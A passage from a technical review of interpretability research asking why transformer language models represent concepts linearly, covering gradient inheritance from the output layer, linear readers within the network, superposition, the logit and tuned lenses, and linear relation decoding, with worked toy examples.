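where Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text before a given token. The value matrix grows more slowly because it cannot pick up B until the output matrix contains some of it.

The formula is the same for every layer, so each layer in this model begins with structure derived from the output. The proof covers only early training, although Im and colleagues report that the learned weights stayed close to the formulas for longer. The proof also assumes a model without normalisation and with one residual-stream entry per vocabulary token, which is too large for real models.

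How much the output shapes a hidden layer by the end of training is a separate matter. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved this exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. Its inputs vary in two binary concepts, shape and colour. They measured the cosine between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones, which is 1 if shape is perfectly linear. Training ends with the hidden layer at

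cosine = [1 − √(ν(in) ν(out))] / [1 + √(ν(in) ν(out))]

Here ν(in) is the strength of the XOR of shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape, and ν(out) is the same ratio for the training targets. If the targets contain no XOR component, ν(out) is zero and the hidden layer's cosine is 1, whatever the value of ν(in). If ν(in) is 1, so that the inputs have a cosine of zero, and ν(out) is 0.04, the hidden layer's cosine is 0.67.

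In this network, a hidden layer inherits linearity from the targets the output has to match. But Yang and colleagues find that in ReLU networks, the hidden layer depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. They also used a squared-error loss, so the result supports an influence of the targets in general rather than the softmax in particular.

The gradient pushes a layer to write a concept along the output's direction, but this does not guarantee that the layer represents the concept. In the XOR network, g reaches layer l along the third axis, as the derivation predicts, yet no linear probe can recover the concept there.

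### Prediction as gradual refinement

The researchers who come closest to the inheritance view describe a transformer as roughly predicting the next token and refining the prediction layer by layer. nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced the logit lens, which decodes an earlier hidden state with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes this as equivalent to exiting the network early. nostalgebraist suggests that GPT-2 converts its input almost immediately into something like a prediction and then refines it.

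It gives two reasons to expect the layers to share the output's coordinates. First, each layer adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the coordinates is easier than changing them. Second, weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights during training, favors several small changes over one large one. For example, splitting a change of size 1 into four changes of size 0.25 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.25.

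Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, take the same view and test it with gradients. If each layer improves the prediction, what it adds should point against the gradient of the loss at that layer. In the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, the cosine between the two was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. They also found that removing any single layer except the first barely increased the loss, which fits the idea that neighbouring layers make small corrections to a shared representation.

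But the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.05 is far larger than the 0.0006 or so that random pairs gave for vectors this long (over 8 million entries, because the hidden states of a whole sequence are joined together). Still, it means that only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. Layers do tend to reduce the loss, but nearly all of what they write lies in other directions, and some of it may be linear features that later blocks use and the output does not.

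The refinement picture and Geva and colleagues' work on feed-forward blocks both concern how predictions form. Neither makes the full inheritance claim that concepts in middle layers are linear because of the softmax. *interpreting GPT* warns that the activations probably contain information that the lens misses.

### Losses at later positions

So far, the argument covers only concepts that help to predict the next token. Attention widens it. The hidden state at one position feeds the attention blocks at later positions, so it also affects the predictions made there, and its gradient includes a term for each of their losses:

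gradient at position i = term from the loss at i + terms from the losses at i + 1, i + 2, …

These extra terms reach layer l in a different form because skip connections stay within a position, so every path from a later loss back to position i goes through at least one attention block. That block's matrices multiply the later token's unembedding rows, which will then generally point in a new direction. Including later positions extends the inheritance argument to any concept that is useful later in the text, but the argument can no longer rely on the signal arriving unchanged.

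Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether these terms produce features. In an artificial task, a small two-layer transformer received a random number x at each position. It sometimes had to output x and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) for the current position did not help with the current answer, but the model computed it anyway, and a linear probe could recover the value after the first layer. When the sum was required 30% of the time, blocking the gradients from later positions raised the loss from 0.003 to 1.03, close to the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero.

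The effect was much smaller in real text. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 when trained normally, 3.40 with gradients from later positions blocked, and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions. So most of the information this model passed forward was information it had already computed to predict the next token. In the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, blocking these gradients hurt performance more as size increased. The next-token version of the inheritance view may therefore be adequate for small models but increasingly incomplete as models grow.

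### Tracing a concept back through an affine map

The gradient argument is about what training encourages. A separate argument is about the trained network, and it does not depend on how training went. Suppose that, for every input, the final hidden state is approximately

h(L) ≈ A h(l) + b

for one fixed matrix A and one fixed vector b. If the vector w reads a concept at the output, then

w · h(L) ≈ w · [A h(l) + b] = (Aᵀw) · h(l) + w · b

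The last term is a constant, so the vector Aᵀw is a linear probe for the same concept at layer l. Steering also works at layer l, since adding v to h(l) changes the reading at the output by approximately (Aᵀw) · v for every prompt.

The inherited direction can be perpendicular to the output's direction. For example, suppose the later layers together rotate the hidden state by 90 degrees, turning (p, q) into (−q, p), and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the dot product of the final state with w = (0, 2). The inherited direction at layer l is then Aᵀw = (2, 0). If the state at layer l is (0.5, −3), the final state is (3, 0.5), and the log-odds are +1. At layer l, the inherited direction gives the same value, (2, 0) · (0.5, −3) = 1, while w gives −6. The cosine between the two directions is zero, which might suggest that the layers have nothing in common, even though all of the linearity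 at layer l follows from the linearity at the output.

*interpreting GPT* uses the same possibility to explain why the logit lens could have failed. If a model rotated its vectors at every layer, it would keep all its information, but the unembedding matrix could not decode its earlier layers. The tuned lens allows for this by training a separate affine map for each layer, so it is a natural test of whether a suitable A exists.

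Requiring one A for all inputs is a strong condition. Almost any network is close to affine for small changes around a single input, but the matrix usually changes with the input. The Jacobian lens, another decoder, averages such matrices over many inputs. In the XOR network, no single A works, for the same reason that no linear probe works. The best affine approximation sets the third entry of the final state to 0.5 for every input, which makes the log-odds 3 when they should be 0 or 6.

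This approximation still gets the other two entries exactly right. If the final hidden state has thousands of entries, an affine map could reproduce nearly all of them and still miss one concept entirely. The error along w is what matters for a particular concept, so a good overall fit is only indirect evidence.

Even a perfect affine map transfers only the concepts that the final hidden state expresses linearly. Any probe that works at the output has a counterpart at layer l, but a probe at layer l has no counterpart at the output if A discards the direction it reads. The affine argument is therefore consistent with probes doing better in the middle of the network than at the end, as they often do in Lee and colleagues' survey. But it cannot explain the extra concepts that those probes find, because the output has no linear version of them to inherit.

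## The view that readers inside the network make features linear

If a concept is linear in a middle layer but not at the output, the unembedding matrix probably didn't make it linear. The main alternative to the inheritance view is that the concept is linear because the blocks after that layer have to use it.

Every attention block and feed-forward block begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, which means taking its dot product with each of the matrix's rows. Anything that takes such a dot product is a linear reader, including the unembedding matrix. In a 32-layer transformer, 16 attention blocks and 16 feed-forward blocks follow layer 16. Each attention block has a query, a key and a value matrix, and each feed-forward block has at least one input matrix, so at least 64 matrices read the hidden state between layer 16 and the unembedding matrix.

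A single feed-forward neuron has activation ReLU(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is the neuron's row of the input matrix and b is a constant. If royalty lies along one direction, a neuron whose w points the same way can respond to it. The expression inside the ReLU, w · h + b, is then a linear probe for royalty. If royalty were instead the XOR of two entries of h, no single neuron could be active in all the royal cases and inactive in the others.

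### The argument from cheap access

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made this argument in general terms. They call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the vector for several features is a weighted sum,

h = x(1) d(1) + x(2) d(2) + …

where d(k) is the direction of feature k and x(k) is its strength. The features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from feature strengths to the vector has to be linear. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, so this is a natural format for it. The next layer can pick out a feature with one set of weights, whereas a nonlinear format would take it more than one step. Directions may also help a network generalise, because whatever it learns to do with a direction in one context applies wherever the direction appears.

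The weighted sum also lets a single neuron use many features at once:

w · h = x(1) [w · d(1)] + x(2) [w · d(2)] + …

With suitable weights, the neuron can count some features in favour and others against, all in one dot product.

The number of features can even exceed the number of entries in h, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a cosine of about 0.31, so a reader for one feature reads 0.31 when only its neighbour is present. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes this interference and leaves 0.69 for the right feature.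 Linear codes can therefore hold many rare features, with some noise.

Lee and colleagues credit a 2023 note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah with this idea, but much of it was already in the 2022 paper. The note appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of early ideas meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. According to the same collection, the linear representation hypothesis "isn't known to be true".

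The best evidence for the linear representation hypothesis was the Othello model, which stores the ownership of a disc linearly but not its colour. The hypothesis had predicted some linear code for the board when the published evidence was against one. The reader view plausibly explains which code the model learned. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own, so later blocks need ownership more than colour.

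### How readers shape earlier layers

Training gives this argument a mechanism, because a neuron's reading vector enters the gradient much as the unembedding rows do. Suppose that an active neuron reads with w and writes its activation along the vector v. If g is the gradient at its output, the neuron adds

(v · g) w

to the gradient at its input. This is one of the indirect terms in the expansion of the gradient across layers.

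In the toy model, g was (0, −1.46) when the next word was "queen". A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) has v · g = −1.46, so it adds (−1.46, 0) to the gradient. This term pushes the earlier hidden state along (1, 0), the direction the neuron reads. The earlier layer therefore learns to help "queen" by writing along a direction that the output layer does not use for gender, since (1, 0) has a dot product of zero with u(queen) − u(king) = (0, 2).

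The reading vector also changes during training. Its gradient is (v · g) h, a multiple of the hidden state, so its updates move it towards the hidden states it receives, while updates to earlier layers move those states towards it. The two can settle on any direction that works for both. On the reader view, the output still has a role, but a smaller one. The output loss supplies the error signal g, while the matrices between the hidden state and the output account for the linear form.

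### The softmax inside attention

Attention comes closer still to the output layer, because it has a softmax of its own. An attention block consists of several heads that work separately. For the current position, a head computes a query vector q, and for each position i up to and including the current one it computes a key vector k(i) = K h(i). Here K is the head's key matrix and h(i) is the hidden state at position i. The attention weight is

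a(i) = exp(q · k(i) / √d) / Z

where d is the number of entries in a key and Z is the total over all the positions. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. For a fixed query, the log-odds of attending to position i over position j are

log [a(i) / a(j)] = q · [k(i) − k(j)] / √d = r · [h(i) − h(j)] / √d

where r = Kᵀq. As at the output, Z cancels. The log-odds are linear in the keys, and the keys are linear in the hidden states, so this is an exact log-odds identity for a middle layer.

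For example, suppose that the text is "The king and the queen spoke, and she", the hidden state is (3, −0.5) at "king" and (3, 0.5) at "queen", and r = (0, 6) for the query at "she". Suppose also that keys have four entries, so √d = 2. The hidden states differ by (0, 1), so the log-odds of attending to "queen" over "king" are (0, 6) · (0, 1) / 2 = 3, and the head gives "queen" about 20 times as much weight as "king". Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state at "king" would make the two weights equal.

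The identity also gives a counterpart to Park and colleagues' Theorem 2.2. Suppose that, for any two words that differ only in gender, the female word's hidden state minus the male word's is a positive multiple of one vector v. Then a query that scores "queen" above "king" also scores "woman" above "man", because both score differences have the same sign as r · v. This arrangement would help a head that attends to female nouns. But the parallel differences are again an assumption.

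Three things complicate this view. Each block reads a normalised hidden state, which rescales r · h(i) by a different factor at each position. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so r depends on the distance between the two positions. More importantly, r changes with the query, whereas an unembedding row is the same for every text. A head can pick out gender with one query and plural nouns with another. Even if each query reads a concept along a fixed direction, that direction could differ between queries.

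### What attention lacks

At the output, the training text provides the correct next token for every prediction. The gradient for a token's logit, averaged over every occurrence of a context, is zero only when the token's predicted probability equals the fraction of those occurrences that the token follows. Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 3 depends on this kind of pressure to make the learned log-odds match those in the text.

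No training text says how much weight a head should give to "queen". Write s(i) for the score q · k(i) / √d, v(i) for the vector that the head copies from position i, o for the weighted sum of these vectors, and g for the gradient at o. Then

gradient for s(i) = a(i) [v(i) − o] · g

Training raises a position's attention score when the vector copied from it would reduce the loss more than the attention-weighted average does. If the vectors copied from "king" and "queen" are the same, the gradient is zero however attention is split between them. The gradient is also zero when later layers have already corrected the prediction. Many different attention patterns can therefore give the same loss, so the loss does not determine the log-odds of attending to one position over another.

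The identity also holds for attention, but no version of Theorem 3 follows because the log-odds of attention have no target. The hidden-state differences between "queen" and "king" and between "woman" and "man" therefore need not point in the same direction.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture alone makes certain features linear. They work with two linear readers, the unembedding matrix and the OV matrix, which is the product of a head's value and output matrices and determines what the head copies once it has chosen a position. They call a feature f communicable if it takes the same value in more than one context and a linear reader W can recover it. In symbols, there must be a fixed vector φ with

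φ · [W h(c)] = G(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the hidden state in context c and G assigns a number to each value of the feature. The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem then says that the part of h(c) that is relevant to f lies in one subspace, which is the same for all contexts.

The proof begins by rewriting the left-hand side as w · h(c), with w = Wᵀφ. If the feature has the same value in contexts c and c′, then

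w · [h(c) − h(c′)] = 0

so the two hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. In the toy model, w = (0, 2) reads the states (3, −0.5) and (5, −0.5) identically, and their shared relevant part is (0, −0.5). The relevant parts for all contexts together span the subspace.

However, the definition of a communicable feature already includes linear decodability. The theorem starts from a feature that can be read with one fixed vector in every context and concludes that the feature lies in a fixed subspace. In the XOR network, the theorem applies at layer l to x and b but not to a, which no linear reader can recover there. The theorem's assumptions include an additive residual stream and weights shared across positions, but the proof uses neither. The same reasoning holds for a random network, or for any table of vectors with one linear readout.

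The theorem's conclusion also covers only the information that one reader uses, and the layer can hold further copies of that information elsewhere in a nonlinear form. Suppose that a layer stores (a, b, x), with x = a XOR b. The vector (1, 0, 0) reads a, so the theorem's subspace is the first axis. But the second and third entries together also determine a, because a = b XOR x.

The best reply is that limited capacity favors linearly decodable features. Saurez and colleagues offer a version of this argument for the output layer. A vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens and a hidden state perhaps 4,000 entries, so the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix have to share directions. Sharing does little harm if the features rarely occur together. They argue that the best arrangement makes each row a weighted sum of a smaller set of feature directions. In the toy model, for example, the rows for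 "queen" and "woman" both contain (0, 1). Each feature can then be read from the hidden state along its direction, which would supply the theorem's premise. However, they compare only two strategies, a separate direction for every token and a shared set of feature directions, and they weigh the drawbacks of each informally. Their argument also concerns the unembedding matrix, so it applies to the final layer rather than the middle layers.

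The reply is more convincing for readers inside the network. Thousands of neurons in later blocks may have to combine the same concept with different others. If the concept has a direction, each neuron can include it with one weight vector. The theorem adds the modest but useful point that a concept one reader uses in every context must be readable along the same vector each time, because a fixed matrix cannot adjust its reading vector to the context. Saurez and colleagues exclude query-key matching from this claim because the reading vector varies there.

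Once a feature has a fixed direction, attention preserves it. If position i holds strength x(i) of a feature along d, the head adds

[a(1) x(1) + a(2) x(2) + …] × OV d

to the current position. The direction changes from d to OV d, which is the same for every text, and the attention weights affect only the strength. In the example above, if the head attends only to "queen" and "king", it copies a gender strength of about 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45. Normalisation behaves similarly, because it maps one fixed direction to another and rescales the strength by a factor that depends on the context.

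Apart from a test with a nonlinear output head, the experiments measure whether a word's own vector matches descriptions of the thing it names. For each attention head in LLaMA-3 8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vector for a word such as "France" with the vectors for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The word was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86 to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset. When they used the words' vectors as classifiers without any training, the best head was right 84% of the time for six classes of animal and 52% for six emotions. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 25% and 17%, compared with 17% for guessing. Picking the best head also inflates these accuracies. The larger model clearly has some directions that many contexts share, but both the reader view and the inheritance view predict this.

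### What a nonlinear code would cost

The XOR network gives a concrete measure of how much cheaper a linear code is. Suppose that a later block needs to compute "a and c", where c is another binary fact with its own entry. If the layer stores a directly, one neuron is enough:

ReLU(a + c − 1)

If the layer stores x = a XOR b and b, one neuron cannot do it, but two in the same block can:

ReLU(x + b + 2c − 2) − 2 ReLU(x + b + 2c − 3)

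An attention head has no neurons to decode the XOR code. By the argument that ruled out a linear probe, no query can score every position where a is 1 above every position where a is 0. A feed-forward block must first recover a with an extra neuron, and only an attention block in a later layer can then select positions by a. With the linear code, a single dot product reads a, so neither the extra neuron nor the extra layer is needed.

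For a single concept, this takes little extra computation. The network needs to unpack a only once, because the result stays in the residual stream for all later readers, and each block has thousands of neurons. The extra computation matters more if a model stores far more features than it has neurons. Unpacking each feature with a separate neuron would then use up whole blocks, while a linear reader can combine hundreds of linearly stored features without unpacking any of them. The XOR code also saves no space, since (x, b) takes up two entries, like (a, b). Keeping it has little benefit unless the network receives the information in that form.

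Other nonlinear codes do save space. Elhage and colleagues describe one that packs two numbers between 0 and 1, p and q, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zp⌋ + q) / Z

Here ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and Z is a whole number, such as 3. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, then ⌊1.5⌋ = 1 and t = 1.4 / 3 ≈ 0.47. A reader decodes t by multiplying it by 3, which gives 1.4. The whole part, 1, places p in the middle third of its range, and the remainder, 0.4, is exactly q. If p and q are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reader guesses that p is at the midpoint of its third, the expected squared error for the pair is about 0.009. The best linear code in one dimension has an error of 0.083, which a reader could get by storing p and always guessing 0.5 for q.

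A network cannot round exactly, but steep linear segments can approximate rounding well enough to keep an advantage over linear codes. Elhage and colleagues estimate that packing and unpacking take 12 neurons for each of the Z segments, or 36 neurons for Z = 3. They doubt that large models use such codes widely, because gradient descent would have to learn matching encoders and decoders, and most computation would require unpacking first. They also note that their comparison gives superposition no chance to help, because it uses one dimension and two numbers that are always present. They expect superposition to outperform these codes in large models, but describe this as intuition.

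Their reasoning leaves room for nonlinear features in the middle layers. Storing a concept compactly and unpacking it later is worthwhile if the concept goes unused in the residual stream for many layers, because the space saved is available to every layer in between. The reader view therefore predicts linearity most strongly just before the layers that use a concept. A probe could fail earlier, while the concept is in storage, and the concept could fade after its last reader. The strength of the preference for linearity would depend on the size and number of readers. It might also depend on the training data, since Lee and colleagues mention how often related words appear together as another possible cause of linearity.

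### Days of the week on a circle

Linear readers make linear codes more likely but do not guarantee them, as one well-established feature shows. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

An idealised circle shows why this arrangement suits linear readers. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced equally around the circle, about 51 degrees apart, which puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A reader that takes the dot product with Tuesday's point gets 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the rest, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.8 responds only to Tuesday. The same works for the other days, so each day is linear in the probing sense, and the seven days use two dimensions instead of the seven that perpendicular directions would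 need.

The order of the days is not linear. The dot product with any fixed direction rises for part of the week and falls for the rest, so it cannot rank the days from Monday to Sunday. No single steering vector moves every day to the next one either. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which still has a higher dot product with Thursday than with any other day.

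Yet a single matrix can map every day to the next one by rotating the plane about 51 degrees, and an attention head could do this with its OV matrix. The circle therefore suits a network made of matrix multiplications, though it is awkward for someone looking for a steering vector.

A network may represent a ring of related features as discrete units instead of a smooth circle. In a preliminary toy experiment, Anthropic gave a small network features spaced around a ring and found signs of this split, though a failure of training may have caused part of it. Vision models represent the orientation of curves in a similar way, using about ten neurons that each respond to a range of angles.

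Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. If the two coordinates of the circle are the features, the days of the week are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues object to this because if researchers can redefine the features after each counterexample, no evidence could refute the hypothesis. The reader view avoids this problem if it predicts only that later blocks can use a code by applying a few matrix multiplications. Most steering depends on a stronger claim, that there is a fixed vector for a concept the researcher has chosen in advance.

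## Can a linear map decode earlier layers into the model's output?

The affine transfer argument assumes that one matrix and one constant vector turn a middle layer's hidden state into approximately the final hidden state, whatever the input. Several experiments bear on this assumption, but they give the map different amounts of freedom. The strictest applies the output layer directly to an earlier hidden state, with no fitting. Others use one map per layer or one per type of fact, and the loosest calculates a new map for every input. The more freedom a map has, the less its success implies that a concept has a fixed direction.

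### Decoding without a fitted map

Write U for the unembedding matrix and norm for the final normalisation. The model's logits are exactly

logits = U norm[h(l) + everything that later layers add]

The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

logit lens = U norm[h(l)]

In the toy model, later layers turn a middle-layer state of (1, 0.4) into a final state of (3, −0.5). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens at the middle layer gives "queen" a probability of 0.67 and "king" 0.30, while the model's final prediction gives "king" 0.73. The lens therefore matches the output only where later layers roughly preserve the tokens' relative scores.

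This condition holds surprisingly well in GPT-2. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often decoded to nonsense, and later ones to words of the right part of speech. In the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top. After "model with 175", for example, an early layer decoded to "million", the model's final choice was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion".

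The lens also failed to decode information that the model clearly had. One prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens decoded the word only in the last layers. The earlier layers must have contained some information about the word, or the last ones could not have retrieved it.

The lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues report that it fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and that OPT model, the top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read, in more than half of the layers. Keeping the last transformer layer in the lens helped only partly on GPT-Neo. On one text, the 2.7-billion-parameter version still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

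Belrose and colleagues also compared the lens's average prediction over a large body of text with the model's. They used the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, weighted by the first set, and is zero when the two sets agree. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gave the tokens that the model favours 16 to 32 times less probability than the model did. By comparison, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differed from those of a 12-billion-parameter one by only 0.0068 bits.

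These failures are evidence that some transformers don't keep the output's coordinates in every layer. Those layers could still have linear features, because they could hold the same information in rotated coordinates. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) notes that in GPT-2, a probe might still find the answer at a layer where the logit lens scores poorly.

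### English words in the middle of multilingual models

Sometimes the logit lens decodes a sensible word that the model never produces. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 prompts with one obvious non-English next word. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends where the translation of "fleur" (flower) belongs. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations so they could track the probabilities of each word and its translation across layers.

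In the translation task and a fill-in-the-blank task, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the probability of the Chinese word overtook it in the last five layers. This pattern held in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. German, French and Russian words gave similar results, and so did a first test on Mistral 7B. The main exception was a task that only required the model to repeat a Chinese word, where the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

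Wendler and colleagues propose that LLaMA-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to the English rows of the unembedding matrix than to the Chinese ones. The result could also mean that the model translates into English and back, since about 90% of its training text was English and only 0.13% Chinese, but they interpret it more cautiously because of a second measurement. They calculated the root mean square of the cosines between a hidden state and every row of the unembedding matrix, and divided it by the same quantity calculated between the rows themselves. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this ratio stayed around 20% until layer 70 and reached about 30% in the last ten layers. Much of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that barely affect any logit.

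The result partly supports the inheritance view. The concept of a flower lies partly along the output's direction for "flower" many layers before the end. But the log-odds of "flower" against its Chinese counterpart have the wrong sign in those layers, so the later layers must do more than sharpen an existing prediction.

This correction could still be linear. Suppose the English word has the unembedding row (1, 1, 0) and the Chinese word has (1, −1, 0). The third entry of the hidden state is −1 if the output should be Chinese and +1 if it should be English. A state of (4, 0.5, −1) gives the English word log-odds of +1 over the Chinese one. If the later layers add three times the third entry to the second, the state becomes (4, −2.5, −1) and the log-odds become −5. For an English prompt, the same operation changes the log-odds from +1 to +7. One matrix therefore produces the correct language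 for both prompts, although the logit lens decodes English from the earlier state in both cases.

A map trained to reproduce the final prediction would learn this matrix and decode Chinese at the middle layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided such a map because the training would hide the English phase they were looking for.

### One affine map for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is a map of this kind. It adds a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l) for each layer:

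tuned lens = U norm[A(l) h(l) + b(l)]

The constant makes up for what the later layers add on average. If they added (2, −0.9) to every state in the toy model, a constant of (2, −0.9) alone would make the lens exact. The matrix corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the covariance of the hidden state's entries drifted steadily with depth, and two entries with unusually large variance appeared at layer 4.

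Belrose and colleagues trained each map to minimise the average over texts of

KL = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

where P(y) is the model's final probability for token y, Q(y) is the lens's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. They kept the model and its unembedding matrix fixed, and started each map as the identity, which is the same as the logit lens. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the true next word, the map has little incentive to learn facts about language that the model lacks.

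"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OPT, BLOOM and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The tuned lens predicted text much better in all of them, including those where the logit lens gave nonsense, and its predictions tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with modestly worse predictions. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. An affine map can therefore recover much of the information behind the next-token prediction well before the output.

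In its appendix, the later paper *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* reports the divergence that remains with tuned lenses for several pairs of models. In Pythia 2.8B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence spiked in the early layers and then fell smoothly until it converged. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, it rose again in the final layers.

GPT-Neo 2.7B and Qwen3-4B use one matrix for both the input embedding and the unembedding, while the models they are paired with have two separately trained ones. The early layers of the models with a shared matrix diverged more, although one might expect sharing to bring them closer to the output's coordinates. In the Qwen pair, the difference lasted until about layer 10. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, such as size or training, but a comparison within the OLMo family gave the same result.

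A map can fit well overall and still miss a concept. In the XOR network, the best affine map from layer l gives the first token a probability of about 0.75 in every case, while the true values are 0.5 and 0.998. The divergence averages 0.30 bits. If only one prediction in a hundred depended on that concept, the average divergence over a whole text would rise by only 0.003 bits, even though the map's output carries no information about the concept.

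Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At a given layer, they searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with the average value. They then removed the same directions while running the model. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. However, even directions with almost no effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model also uses information that the lens does not.

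In another test, they replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from a different text and compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These checks show that the lens doesn't depend mainly on accidental correlations, but not that the model itself gets from layer 18 to the output by anything like an affine map. Barez and colleagues add that training the map to match the final prediction may hide the intermediate steps of the computation. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for the same reason.

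Still, the lens does not always agree with the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols along the way. The true probabilities of the next symbol are known for such sequences. Tuned-lens predictions from the middle layers of Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3 models were closer to these probabilities than the models' own final predictions. Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they gave models worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. If the later layers were close to one fixed affine map, the lens would have reproduced the worse final predictions. In these cases, the later layers transform some inputs in a way that no fixed map for ordinary text captures.

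### One map for each relation

One way to reduce the variety of inputs is to fix the question. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this with facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at a middle layer at "Davis", the last token of the subject, and o the final hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis plays the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether one map works for every musician:

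o ≈ β W s + b

They calculated W from eight example musicians instead of training it. For each musician, they computed the Jacobian, a matrix of how each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s, and then averaged the eight matrices. The averaged matrix underestimates how much o changes, which they attribute to normalisation, so they scaled the matrix up by a factor β. The map replaces both the feed-forward blocks and the attention that carries information from "Davis" to the last token.

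Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and counted only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same top token as the model for more than 60% of the subjects. GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, but none of the linear methods, including regression, agreed with it more than 6% of the time. The map tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this set of answers may be too large for one layer to encode linearly.

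A linear map can also be inverted. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final hidden state o′ for a guitarist and changed the subject's state by

Δs = W⁺ (o′ − o)

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. On selected relations, this worked about as well as swapping in the guitarist's whole hidden state. Putting the "guitar" row of the unembedding matrix in place of s did not match it. In these middle layers, then, the fact has a usable direction that differs from the output's direction, as the affine transfer argument allows. The output's direction for "guitar" against "trumpet" corresponds to

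Wᵀ [u(guitar) − u(trumpet)]

at the subject's position. Relation decoding is the best evidence that this kind of transfer occurs in real models, but it holds within one relation at a time.

The linear map also works only over part of the network. When decoding the sport an athlete plays, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then its accuracy collapsed. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came straight after the athlete's name, accuracy kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that late layers at the subject's position discard facts about the subject to make room for the next-token prediction. This would help explain why many probes do best in the middle of the network.

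The map can recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. Their map, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time.

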